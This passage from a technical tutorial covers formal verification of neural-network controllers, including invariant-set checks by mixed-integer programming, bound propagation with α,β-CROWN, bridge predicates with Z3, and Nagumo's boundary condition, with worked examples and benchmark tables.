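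A nonlinear plant again needs an enclosure, such as the lookup tables of the previous section, and so do smooth activation functions such as tanh in the network. If the check passes, it still proves that S maps into itself, but a failure may come from the enclosure. Running the solver's proposed counterexample through one step of the true loop can settle some of these failures, because if the next state leaves S, then S does not map into itself.

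### What drives solving time

With N unstable neurons there are up to 2^N combinations of binary values, and the solver tries to rule out most of them without checking each one. Tjeng and colleagues measured how long this takes on image classifiers, proving for each picture that no small change to it alters the network's classification. They compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs but different training. One had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per picture, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds.

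Tighter bounds L and U leave fewer unstable neurons, so they are worth computing carefully. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for the neurons that this does not prove stable. When they replaced L and U by −M and M, with M the larger of −L and U for each neuron, the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and the time to compute the bounds beforehand rose from 3.4 to 4,465 seconds.

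These figures do not apply directly to control. Controllers are usually much smaller than image classifiers, but a one-step check covers all of S rather than a small neighbourhood of one input, so a larger share of neurons is likely to switch between active and inactive.

Even the best L and U can leave the relaxation loose, because they don't depend on which inputs produced s. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) give the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) for x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 its output is 0, yet the relaxation allows anything up to 0.25. They derive the tightest linear description of a single neuron. The number of inequalities in it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the solver can start without them and, when needed, find the most violated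 one in linear time and add it.

On 100 problems with a small image classifier, this cut the average time from 1,233 to 174 seconds. The standard encoding left 79 of the 100 unfinished after half an hour. The time fell because a tighter relaxation can shrink the search tree considerably, which is the reason *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) gives for why relaxations matter.

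### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* computes an upper bound by working through the network layer by layer, without any search over binary variables. Its simplest form computes an interval for each neuron. For x in [−2, 2], the hidden neurons have outputs in [0, 3] and [0, 1], which gives the interval [−2, 2] for the control input u = 1 − z₁ + z₂. The true range is only [−1, 1], because both neurons depend on the same x, which the interval calculation ignores. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which introduced the library auto_LiRPA, notes that such interval bounds can be very loose.

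The check would fail even if we knew the exact range of u, because bounding the plant and network separately still allows x = 2 together with u = 1. That combination gives 2.4 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.5, which is outside the interval, although the network's output at x = 2 is actually −1.

Affine bounds keep the connection between u and x. They enclose the network's output between two functions of the form "linear in x plus a constant". On [−2, 2], for instance,

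−x/2 − 1/2 ≤ π(x) ≤ −x/2 + 1/2.

Substituting the upper bound on the network's output into the plant equation gives x⁺ ≤ 1.2x − 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7x + 0.6. The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2.0, so the check just succeeds. The lines −2x/3 ± 1/3 also enclose the network's output and lie closer together. The upper line touches the output at x = 2, so it gives a bound on x⁺ of 1.5, which is the exact maximum.

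To find such lines, a tool first encloses each unstable neuron between an upper and a lower line. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers. For a ReLU, the upper line is the edge of the triangle, U(s − L)/(U − L), and the lower line is αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The tool then works backwards from the quantity being bounded. It substitutes the upper line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each neuron with a negative one, and repeats this through the earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain.

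In the example the quantity is 1.2x − z₁ + z₂ + 1 + w. The neuron z₂ has a positive coefficient, so (x + 2)/4 takes its place. The neuron z₁ has a negative one, so α(x + 1) does. With w = 0.1 the result is

x⁺ ≤ (1.45 − α)x + 1.6 − α,

which is 4.5 − 3α at x = 2. Setting α = 0 gives 4.5 and the check fails, while α = 1 gives the exact 1.5. Any α from 5/6 upwards is enough. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on auto_LiRPA, includes a routine that adjusts α for each neuron to improve the final bound.

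The method also needs L and U for every neuron. It can get them by treating each neuron's input as the quantity to bound and running the same backward pass on the part of the network before that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The last operation, maximising an affine function over a box, also takes little computation. The tool sets each variable to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the lower end if it is negative.

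### Plant and network in one graph

The backward pass above started from the next state rather than the network's output, so it combined the plant's term 1.2x with the network's −x, leaving 0.2x, before the tool computed a maximum. Bounding the plant's term and the network's output separately misses this cancellation.

To do the same for other loops, a tool represents the entire step as one *computation graph*, a network of elementary operations such as additions, products and ReLUs, in which each node passes its result on to the next. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* extended affine bounds from particular network architectures to general graphs of this kind. Each operation only needs its own pair of affine bounds. For a sum these are exact. For a product pq, with p at most p_max and q at least q_min, one valid upper bound is

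pq ≤ q_min·p + p_max·q − p_max·q_min,

because (p_max − p)(q − q_min) cannot be negative. For a sine, Li and colleagues use tangents and chords. A nonlinear plant therefore adds bounding error of its own, even where the bounds on the network are exact.

### Splitting the set

When a bound is too loose, the tool can divide S into smaller pieces and check that each piece maps into S. It does not have to map into itself. Cutting [−2, 2] at −1, 0 and 1 rescues even the method that bounds plant and network separately:

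| Piece | Exact range of u | Bound on the next state |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | 1 | [−1.5, −0.1] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [−1.3, 1.1] |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1.1, 1.3] |
| [1, 2] | −1 | [0.1, 1.5] |

All four bounds lie inside [−2, 2]. Cutting only at 0 would give an upper bound of 2.5, and cutting only at −1 and 1 would give 2.3. Cutting also helps affine bounds, because both neurons are stable on each of the four pieces, so the affine description of the network is exact.

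In α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region is a form of branch-and-bound. The verifier first runs a gradient search for a counterexample, then one pass of bound propagation over the whole region. If neither gives an answer, it halves every undecided box and bounds the halves, processing up to tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It sometimes cuts a box along its longest side, but more often along the side whose length times the absolute value of its coefficient in the affine bound is greatest, since that variable contributes most to the bound's variation. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive.

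The verifier can also split on neurons, as a mixed-integer solver does, by treating the cases s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0 separately. Li and colleagues, some of whom also develop the verifier, report that this can settle a question completely without dividing the input region. They argue that bound propagation scales much better than mixed-integer programming because it makes full use of graphics processors.

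One restriction matters for polytopes. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, so the user encloses S in a box and asks for a proof that every x in the box either lies outside S or has its next state in S. For facet i this means that at least one of the following holds:

H_i x⁺ ≤ h_i, or H_1 x > h_1, or …, or H_k x > h_k.

The verifier discards a piece of the box as soon as its bounds prove any one of these inequalities on the whole piece. It discards pieces well outside S quickly, but may need to divide pieces that straddle the boundary of S further. The programming interface accepts only strict inequalities for the outputs, so a bound that exactly equals its limit, such as the 2.0 above, would not pass.

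### Dividing the proof between two tools

When Zhou and Tripakis studied the one-step check in 2023, they found no tool that handled all of it well. SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true, could express any plant but were too slow on networks of realistic size. Network verifiers could check the network quickly but could not express the plant.

Their solution places a condition called a *bridge* between the two. Written with a for the network's output, the check splits into two parts:

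- if x is in S and a = π(x), then (x, a) satisfies the bridge;
- if (x, a) satisfies the bridge, then every next state the plant allows is in S.

If both parts hold, S is invariant. The first part involves only the network and the second only the plant, so each can be checked with the tool suited to it.

A bridge that restricts only a would be simplest, but it can fail to prove that an invariant set is invariant, as Zhou and Tripakis show with a small counter. The counter's state s is a whole number that returns to 0 if a ≥ 0 and goes up by 1 otherwise. The network outputs −1 for the states 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 1 for the state 3, so the set {0, 1, 2, 3} is invariant. The tightest restriction that a bridge over actions can place on a is that it is −1 or 1. This still allows a = −1 at s = 3, which would make the next state 4, outside the set. Like the bound of 3.5, the bridge loses the information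 about which action belongs to which state.

A bridge over both the state and the action avoids the problem. For the counter, this bridge is "s is 0, 1 or 2 and a = −1, or s = 3 and a = 1". Zhou and Tripakis prove that such a bridge exists whenever S is invariant, because in the worst case it can repeat the network's full description. That worst-case bridge would be useless in practice, since the second part would again contain the whole network.

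Their algorithm looks for a simpler bridge. It covers S with boxes p₁, …, p_n and pairs each box p_i with a guaranteed range ψ_i for the network's output on it. The bridge is the condition that, for some i, x lies in p_i and a lies in ψ_i. The table for [−2, 2] is such a bridge, with four pairs. The first part of the proof then holds automatically, and the second separates into n small questions about the plant. A computer can answer these in parallel, as Zhou and Tripakis point out in their talk on the method.

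The search starts with S itself as the only box on a list. It then repeats the following:

1. take a box p from the list and compute the output range ψ with auto_LiRPA;
2. ask the SMT solver Z3 whether every state in p, combined with every action in ψ, leads into S, and if so, add the pair to the bridge;
3. otherwise ask whether all these combinations lead out of S, and if so, stop, because S is not invariant;
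4. otherwise cut p in half along every dimension and put the pieces on the list.

When the list is empty, the proof is complete. It may never become empty, because a continuous state space always allows further cuts.

The third operation allows the algorithm to refute invariance. Failing to find a bridge proves nothing by itself, but if every combination in a box leads out of S, the network's actual output does too. This condition is stricter than necessary, because one escaping state would be enough, but the algorithm needs a whole box of them. With a disturbance, it also requires the state to escape for every value of the disturbance, although one value is enough to break robust invariance. If a set fails only under some disturbances, the algorithm could keep splitting forever.

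### The maze experiments

The test problem, which Zhou and Tripakis call a 2D maze, is a point moving in the plane. The network reads the position (x, y) and outputs (a, b), and the next position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The point starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and it should travel to the square where both coordinates lie between 0.8 and 0.9. It must stay within 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. In a second version, a factor between 0.5 and 1, not known in advance, multiplies each movement.

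For each version they trained nine networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. The candidate set in all 18 cases was the box 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95, 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. It contains the starting positions and lies inside the permitted region, so only the one-step check remained. They compared their algorithm with Z3 running on the undivided formula, with a limit of one hour. Times are in seconds.

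| Network | Z3 alone, fixed movement | With bridge | Splits | Z3 alone, uncertain movement | With bridge | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 12 | 39.73 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 2×40 | 113.69 | 0.70 | 13 | 296.61 | 0.66 | 13 |
| 2×48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 10 | 3,002.20 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 2×56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | 8 | over 1 hour | 0.46 | 9 |
| 2×64 | over 1 hour | 0.76 | 15 | over 1 hour | 0.61 | 12 |
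| 2×128 | over 1 hour | 2.21 (refuted) | 64 | over 1 hour | 1.43 | 28 |
| 2×256 | over 1 hour | 1.68 | 27 | over 1 hour | 1.18 | 23 |
| 2×512 | over 1 hour | 3.04 | 60 | over 1 hour | 2.30 | 45 |
| 2×1024 | over 1 hour | 1.94 | 38 | over 1 hour | 5.23 | 102 |

The algorithm proved the candidate invariant in 17 cases and refuted it in one, the 2×128 network with fixed movement. The number of splits depends only loosely on the size of the network. With fixed movement, the largest network needed 38 splits, fewer than the network half as wide. Each split turns one box into four, so auto_LiRPA bounded 153 boxes for the largest network, and 115 of them ended up in the bridge.

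The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Z3 is a general-purpose solver and Zhou and Tripakis did not try a mixed-integer one, which could encode the maze with fixed movement exactly. The comparison also involves only two state variables. Cutting a box in half along every dimension produces four pieces here, but it would produce 4,096 for a plant with twelve state variables. α,β-CROWN avoids that growth by cutting along one dimension at a time, though it may then need many more rounds.

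Zhou and Tripakis also ran two finite-horizon tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the maze with fixed movement. Both finished within seconds. NNV failed to prove safety over 50 steps for the 2×40 and 2×512 networks, and JuliaReach failed over a matching time span for 2×512 and 2×1024. In each case, the computed sets extended beyond the permitted region, while the invariant box proved the loop safe for all time.

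The 2×128 network is the reverse case. Its candidate box is not invariant, but no failure is reported for either tool on this network, so the loop seems to be safe for at least 50 steps. Refuting a candidate shows only that this one set is not invariant, and the loop may still be safe. Zhou and Tripakis write that their method verified safety in every scenario, which overlooks this network.

### What verifiers can now encode

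Zhou and Tripakis had tried two ways of giving the undivided check to a network verifier. One was to state the plant's equation as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, but the verifiers accepted only separate conditions on each, and x + 0.1a mixes the two. The other was to build the plant into the network as extra layers. This failed because the verifiers supported too few operations, and typically could not even handle adding a network's input to its output. They expected such limits to ease over time, but saw uncertain plants as a further obstacle, because a network computes a single output for each input.

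By May 2026 these obstacles had largely disappeared, at least for α,β-CROWN. The first worked example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues is a step of the form x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN is a small ReLU network. The maze with fixed movement has the same form. The user writes the step as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common neural network library, and the verifier extracts the computation graph from that code. Supported operations include basic arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, minimum and maximum, and the common activation functions.

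Disturbances no longer need special treatment either. Li and colleagues make the disturbance w a second input with its own box, so the verifier bounds the next state over all pairs (x, w), and the graph still computes one output for each pair. In the maze with uncertain movement, the unknown factor would become an input between 0.5 and 1, and the step would need one more product per coordinate. When Li and colleagues treat disturbances, they define the set to be certified with a Lyapunov function instead of a list of facets, but the verifier handles it through the same either-or conditions.

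If a plant is built from operations the neural network verifier supports, the verifier can therefore do the whole one-step check, and the user needs no bridge predicate. Zhou and Tripakis's method of splitting the check is still useful for plants with logical rules, such as the counter that resets at certain actions, because an SMT solver can handle those rules directly.

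## Checking the boundary in continuous time

A one-step check has to cover every state in the candidate set, because a single step can carry the state from deep inside the set to outside it. In continuous time, the state follows an unbroken path that must cross the boundary to leave the set, so it is enough to check the direction of motion at the boundary. Nagumo's theorem (1942) gives the precise condition.

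### Nagumo's theorem

Take a loop ẋ = f(x) and a *closed* set S, meaning one that contains its own boundary. The theorem assumes that from every starting state in some open region around S, the equation has exactly one solution, and that this solution exists for all later time. In the form that Berkane (2020), in *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones*, uses, S is then invariant if and only if f(x) lies in the *tangent cone* of S at every x in S. The tangent cone at x contains the directions that point into S or along its boundary. Formally, a direction z belongs to it when

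lim inf (τ → 0⁺) dist(x + τz, S)/τ = 0,

so that arbitrarily short moves τz end at a distance from S that is negligible compared with τ. At an interior point, a short enough move in any direction stays in S. The cone there contains every direction, and there is nothing to check.

For a polytope Hx ≤ h the condition becomes one maximisation per facet. On facet i, where H_i x = h_i, the outward speed must not be positive:

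max H_i f(x, π(x), w) ≤ 0,

where the maximum runs over all x on that facet and all w within the bound. At a corner, the condition must hold for every facet that meets there. Compared with the discrete check, x ranges over a facet instead of all of S, and the limit is 0 instead of h_i.

If a smooth function g describes the set as g(x) ≤ 0, the condition is ∇g(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 wherever g(x) = 0. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020) point out in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* that this version requires the gradient ∇g to be non-zero on the boundary. For example, x² ≤ 0 describes the single point 0, where the gradient of x² is zero. The condition therefore holds for ẋ = 1, even though the state leaves the point immediately.

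The condition must also hold at every boundary point, not just at a sample. If the state moves steadily to the right, its motion at the top of a disc is tangent to the disc, so the condition holds there. But a trajectory that starts at the top leaves the disc immediately, because the condition fails at the boundary points just to the right.

The condition also relies on the assumption that each starting point has only one solution. For example, ẋ = 3x^(2/3) with the set x ≤ 0 meets the condition, because the speed at the boundary is zero. From x = 0, the solution x(t) = 0 stays in the set, but x(t) = t³ is also a solution, and it leaves. Ghorbal and Sogokon note that Nagumo's original result did not assume uniqueness, and it guaranteed only that at least one solution stays in the set. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* presents the theorem in this weaker form,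 which is not enough for a safety proof.

Solutions are unique if f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that, near any state, f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x. ReLU networks have this property, so the closed loop has it whenever the plant does. A controller that switches abruptly between a few actions, like those Bacci and colleagues verified, lacks this property, and this form of the theorem does not apply to it. According to *Characterizing Safety* (2019), extensions of the theorem usually relax the uniqueness assumption, the smoothness of the boundary or the tangency condition. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a strict version, which uses a smaller cone and covers small perturbations of f.

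### The running example again

The continuous-time counterpart of the running example is

ẋ = 0.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and u = −clip(x, −1, 1).

The boundary of [−a, a] consists of two points. At x = a the worst disturbance is 0.1, so the condition is

0.2a − clip(a, −1, 1) + 0.1 ≤ 0.

For a ≤ 1 this gives a ≥ 0.125, and for a ≥ 1 it gives a ≤ 4.5. The condition at −a is the same by symmetry. The interval is therefore robustly invariant exactly when 0.125 ≤ a ≤ 4.5, as in discrete time.

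The two answers agree because the discrete loop's next state was x + ẋ, and its worst cases also lay at the end points. They can disagree when the controller overshoots. With u = −3x and no disturbance, the discrete loop follows x⁺ = −1.8x and leaves every interval [−a, a] unless it starts at zero, but the continuous loop follows ẋ = −2.8x and stays in any such interval it starts in.

Checking only the boundary also makes the network easier to bound. At x = 2 the network has a single possible input, and its output is −1. Even the crude method that bounds the plant and network separately then gives ẋ ≤ 0.4 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.5, so the check passes. In discrete time the same method succeeded only after cutting the interval into four pieces. With n state variables, a face of a box fixes one variable and leaves n − 1 free, so the bounds are no longer exact, but the network's inputs still cover a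 smaller region than the whole box.

### One rate for each face

Harapanahalli and colleagues built a certification method for boxes on this idea. Its basic tool is an *inclusion function*, which takes a box and returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every component of ẋ over that box. The simplest kind chains interval bounds for elementary operations. Another kind uses a J that encloses all values of the plant's partial derivatives over the box, so f(x) lies in f(c) + J·(x − c) for any fixed point c in the box.

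For the network, the method takes two affine bounds with the same slope C:

Cx + d_low ≤ π(x) ≤ Cx + d_high.

CROWN, a bound-propagation algorithm, supplies the affine bounds on the controller. If J_x and J_u enclose the plant's derivatives with respect to the state and the input, and C is the slope of the controller's bounds, the closed loop has slope J_x + J_u·C. Adding these terms before multiplying by the range of x preserves the controller's stabilising effect. In the example, J_x = 0.2 and J_u = 1. On [−2, 2], the bounds −2x/3 ± 1/3 from the previous section give a closed-loop slope of 0.2 − 0.667 = −0.467. At x = 2, the resulting upper bound on ẋ is −0.5, which is the exact maximum.

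The method has to evaluate the bounds on ẋ separately on each face. Over the whole interval [−2, 2], ẋ ranges from −0.9 to 0.9, because the controller pushes the state right on one side of the origin and left on the other. These bounds don't show whether the state can leave the interval.

Harapanahalli and colleagues collect the face-by-face bounds in an *embedding system*. For a plant with n state variables it has 2n variables, namely the lower and upper limits of a box in each direction, and they move as follows:

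- the lower limit in direction i moves at the lower bound of ẋ_i on the lower face;
- the upper limit in direction i moves at the upper bound of ẋ_i on the upper face.

If all n lower limits have rates of at least zero and all n upper limits have rates of at most zero, the box is robustly invariant. One evaluation of the embedding system gives all 2n rates, so it is enough to prove invariance when the rates meet these conditions.

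A wrong sign usually doesn't disprove invariance, since it may come from a loose bound. It does if the inclusion function is *minimal*, meaning it returns the exact minimum and maximum on each face. For a linear plant with a ReLU network, mixed-integer programs like those in the previous section compute these values, one program per face. If the controller receives an imprecise measurement of the state, the method bounds the network over a box widened by the measurement error.

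### From one invariant box to a nested family

Once a box passes the sign test, integrating the embedding system forward in time produces more invariant boxes. This requires a *monotone* inclusion function, one that never returns looser bounds for a smaller box. With such a function, a box that starts inside another stays inside as both evolve. A box that passes the test initially shrinks or stays the same, so the box a moment later lies inside it. This nesting persists, so the box never grows, it keeps passing the sign test, and every box along the way is invariant.

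In the example, the upper limit of the starting box [−4, 4] initially moves at the rate 0.8 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.1. The half-width follows 4.5 − 0.5e^(0.2t) until it reaches 1 after 9.7 units of time, and then it approaches 0.125. Integrating backwards from [−4, 4] makes the half-width grow towards 4.5. The family therefore covers every invariant interval [−a, a] except those with half-widths 0.125 and 4.5, which it approaches as limits.

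The box at time t also contains every state the loop can reach at time t from the starting box, so the same computation is a reachability analysis. Its limit is a box to which all trajectories from the starting box converge.

### Sets that are not boxes

Many mechanical systems have no invariant box at all. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, explain why with a mass that moves along a line. Its position x₁ and velocity x₂ obey

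ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u.

The box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 includes the state (1, 1), where the position is at its limit and still increasing. The force u changes only the velocity, so no controller can keep the state in the box. Every other box around the origin has a corner with the same problem.

A change of coordinates solves the problem for this system. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the coordinates y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂ turn the closed loop into ẏ₁ = −y₁ and ẏ₂ = −2y₂. Both coordinates shrink independently, so every box around the origin in these coordinates is invariant. In the original coordinates, the box |y₁| ≤ 1/2, |y₂| ≤ 1/2 is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0.5), (1, −1.5), (0, −0.5) and (−1, 1.5), so the velocity is negative where the position is largest.

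Harapanahalli and colleagues had already used this technique in 2023. They choose an invertible matrix T, set y = Tx and look for an invariant box in y, which corresponds to a parallelotope in x. The only change to the network is an extra linear layer at the front that converts y back to x. To choose T, they linearise the closed loop around its resting point and use the Jordan decomposition, which separates the motion into components that are as independent as possible. They evaluate the plant's derivatives in the original coordinates because the transformed equations are often complicated and give loose interval bounds.

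A parallelotope in n dimensions has only n pairs of facets. Harapanahalli and Coogan extended the method to polytopes with more pairs by treating each facet direction as a coordinate of a larger system. For the moving mass, they keep the original box and add the condition |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, which cuts off the troublesome corner and leaves a hexagon. On the facet x₁ = 1, the velocity is now at most 0, so the position cannot increase. On the facet x₁ + x₂ = 1, the outward speed is exactly −2. The method certifies an upper bound of −4/3, which is looser but still negative, as the proof requires.

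The certified polytope can be small. Harapanahalli and Coogan certified a polytope with a volume of 0.00152 for a three-state segway model, whose controller they also trained so that an invariant set would exist. An earlier method, FI-ODE, certified a set about a hundred times as large, with a volume of 0.158, by sampling the boundary of a Lyapunov function's level set. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that their set is smaller because they fixed the polytope in advance, while FI-ODE shapes its set during training.

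### The leader-follower experiment

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the parallelotope method on two vehicles, a leader and a follower, moving in a plane. Each vehicle has two position and two velocity coordinates, so the system has eight state variables. Each acceleration saturates smoothly at 20 and has a disturbance of up to 0.005. A ReLU network with layer sizes 4×100×100×2 steers the leader, and the follower tracks it with a conventional linear controller. The network was trained on 5.7 million examples to imitate a controller that drives the vehicle to the origin around four circular obstacles.

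They first simulated the undisturbed loop until it settled, with both vehicles about 0.01 from the origin. The linearisation there has eight negative eigenvalues, between −6 and −0.93, so small deviations die out. They chose a box in the transformed coordinates with half-widths of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11, depending on the direction. The box passed the sign test, and the whole verification took 0.38 seconds.

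In the original coordinates, this first certified set lies within the following distances of the resting point:

| State variables | Greatest possible deviation |
|---|---|
| Leader's position and velocity | 0.06 |
| Follower's position | 0.25 |
| Follower's velocity | 0.325 |

They next integrated the embedding system forward for 90 steps of 0.1 time units, until it had nearly converged, and backward in steps of 0.05 until the sign test failed. Together with the first set, this gave 93 nested parallelotopes in 40.28 seconds, so the backward run seems to have added only two sets larger than the first. Integration in finite steps is approximate, but each step already computes the rates, and their signs show whether the current box is invariant.

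The certified region is tiny compared with the space in which the network has to work. The obstacles are centred at (±4, ±4) with a radius of 2.25, so each begins about 3.4 from the origin, more than fifty times as far as the leader can stray in the first set. The proof shows that the vehicles stay near the resting point once they are there, but not that the leader avoids the obstacles on its way.

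### A finite list of points

When the plant is linear and the network is piecewise linear, the boundary condition can be checked exactly at finitely many points. In *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023) divide each facet of the candidate set into pieces using the network's affine regions, which are convex polytopes. On each piece, the outward speed is an affine function of the state, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. The set is invariant if and only if the outward speed is zero or negative at every such corner.

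Suppose the moving mass has a force limit of 1, so that u = −clip(2x₁ + 3x₂, −1, 1), and take a hexagon half as large as before:

|x₁| ≤ 0.5, |x₂| ≤ 0.5 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 0.5.

The controller saturates where 2x₁ + 3x₂ = ±1. These two lines meet the hexagon's boundary at two of its six corners and at two other points, (−0.25, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.5). It is therefore enough to check the outward speed at the six corners and these two points. On the facet x₂ = 0.5, for instance, the outward speed is −0.5 at x₁ = −0.5 and −1 at both x₁ = −0.25 and x₁ = 0. The outward speed is not positive at any of the eight points, so the hexagon is invariant.

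The candidate set need not be convex. Jouret and colleagues allow a polytope with polytopic holes that represent obstacles. The sign reverses on the faces of a hole, because the state must not move into the hole.

Their algorithm finds the points by going through the network layer by layer. Each neuron's breakpoint cuts the regions from the previous layer along a hyperplane. The algorithm can ignore any region that doesn't touch the boundary of the candidate set, along with all the smaller regions that later layers would cut from it.

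The first test system is a robot that moves in the plane with the velocity the network outputs. It must stay in the square |x|, |y| ≤ 5 and avoid two obstacles. The second system is a row of wagons connected by springs and dampers, with two state variables per wagon. The running times are for an ordinary 2016 laptop.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Affine regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
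| Robot | 2 | 2×16 | 125 | 28 s |
| Robot | 2 | 2×64 | 477 | 307 s |
| Robot | 2 | 2×256 | 1,835 | 4,541 s |
| Robot | 2 | 8×32 | 862 | 1,185 s |
| 1 wagon | 2 | 2×8 | 37 | 6 s |
| 2 wagons | 4 | 2×8 | 253 | 62 s |
| 3 wagons | 6 | 2×8 | 1,937 | 384 s |
| 4 wagons | 8 | 2×8 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

The number of state variables affects the running time most. With only 16 hidden neurons, going from two to eight state variables multiplied the time by about 270. The number of corners per region can grow exponentially with the dimension, and Jouret and colleagues know of no formal estimate for the number of regions. Harapanahalli and colleagues handled eight state variables and 200 hidden neurons in under a second, but their test can fail even when the set is invariant.

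Jouret and colleagues report running times but not which sets turned out to be invariant. Their candidate set for the wagons cannot be invariant. It limits each position to between 0 and 1 and each speed to at most the position, so it contains states where a wagon is at 1 and still moving outwards, and no controller can keep that wagon in the set. The running times are still a fair measure of the work, because the published algorithm checks every corner even after it has found a violation.

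The method assumes a linear plant without disturbances. An additive disturbance would be easy to include, because it only adds its worst-case contribution to the outward speed on each facet. Nonlinear plants and smooth activation functions are harder, and Jouret and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Controllers that act only at intervals

Both methods from 2023 assume that the network reads the state and updates the control input continuously. A digital controller holds the control input constant for a whole sampling period. When the state reaches the boundary, the input may still be based on an earlier state, so the boundary condition no longer guarantees invariance.

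In the running example, the interval [−1, 1] is invariant under continuous control. If the controller instead reads the state once every 2 time units, it applies u = −1 for a whole period after reading x = 1. If w = −0.1 throughout, the state passes the origin and reaches −1.21, which is outside the interval. In this loop, all the intervals with 0.125 ≤ a ≤ 4.5 stay invariant for periods of up to about 1.1.

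Other loops tolerate no delay. Suppose a controller sets the velocity of a point in the plane, always at right angles to the line from the origin to the point. Under continuous control, the point circles the origin forever, so the unit disc is invariant. If the controller holds its output for a period δ, a point on the edge moving at speed 1 follows the tangent and ends at distance √(1 + δ²) from the origin, which is outside the disc for every δ > 0.

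Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, restore the guarantee with an extra margin. They describe the safe set as h(x) ≤ 0. The usual continuous-time condition is ḣ ≤ α(−h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It lets the state approach the boundary but not cross it. For a controller with period δ, they require at each reading

ḣ ≤ α(−h) − ν,

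where ν bounds the error that can build up before the next reading. One choice is ν = L·δ·V. Here V is the plant's greatest speed, so the state moves at most δV in one period, and L bounds how fast the terms in the condition change with the state. Another choice is ν = δη/2, where η bounds the second derivative of h. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half as large.

The margin can keep the controller from steering the system into a strip just inside the boundary. With the first choice, the strip's width in h shrinks in proportion to δ. The second choice, α(−h) = −γh/δ with γ between 0 and 1, makes the width shrink in proportion to δ².

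*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) covers input delays, and *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) covers safety limits that depend on both state and input. These conditions are rules for choosing a safe input while the system runs. A verifier could test one of them on a finished network, but it would have to check every state from which the loop can reach the boundary within one period, not just the boundary itself. The alternative is the one-step check from one reading to the next, which needs a separate proof for the time between readings.

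## Why a safe set often fails the one-step check

The one-step check can fail on a candidate set even though every trajectory of the loop stays safe. There are three possible reasons:

- some state in the set really leaves it in one step, so the set is not invariant;
- the set is invariant, but the computed bounds on the next state are too loose to prove it;
- the loop is safe, but no set of the chosen shape, such as a box, is invariant.

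The right remedy depends on why the set fails the check. Tighter bounds cannot make a set pass if it is not invariant, and resizing a box does not help if every box fails.

### The margin rule

In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, take an interval [−a, a] with a ≤ 1. The network's output there is exactly −x, so the largest next state is 0.2a + 0.1. The *margin* is the distance from this exact maximum to the facet at a:

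a − (0.2a + 0.1) = 0.8a − 0.1.

Suppose a tool cuts the interval into cells of width h and bounds the plant and the network separately. On the cell [r − h, r], the plant's term 1.2x is at most 1.2r and the network's output is at most −(r − h). The bound on the next state is therefore

1.2r − (r − h) + 0.1 = 0.2r + 0.1 + h,

which exceeds the true maximum on the cell by h. The bound is largest on the topmost cell, where r = a, so the check passes only if h ≤ 0.8a − 0.1. In other words, the bounding error must not exceed the margin. By symmetry, the lower facet gives the same condition.

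| Interval | Exact upper end after one step | Margin | Bound with 1 cell | With 7 cells | With 65 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.2, 0.2] | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.197 | 0.146 |
| [−0.13, 0.13] | 0.126 | 0.004 | 0.386 | 0.163 | 0.130 |
| [−0.125, 0.125] | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.161 | 0.129 |
| [−0.11, 0.11] | 0.122 | −0.012 | 0.342 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

The interval [−0.2, 0.2] needs 7 cells and [−0.13, 0.13] needs 65. No finite number is enough for [−0.125, 0.125], although it is invariant.

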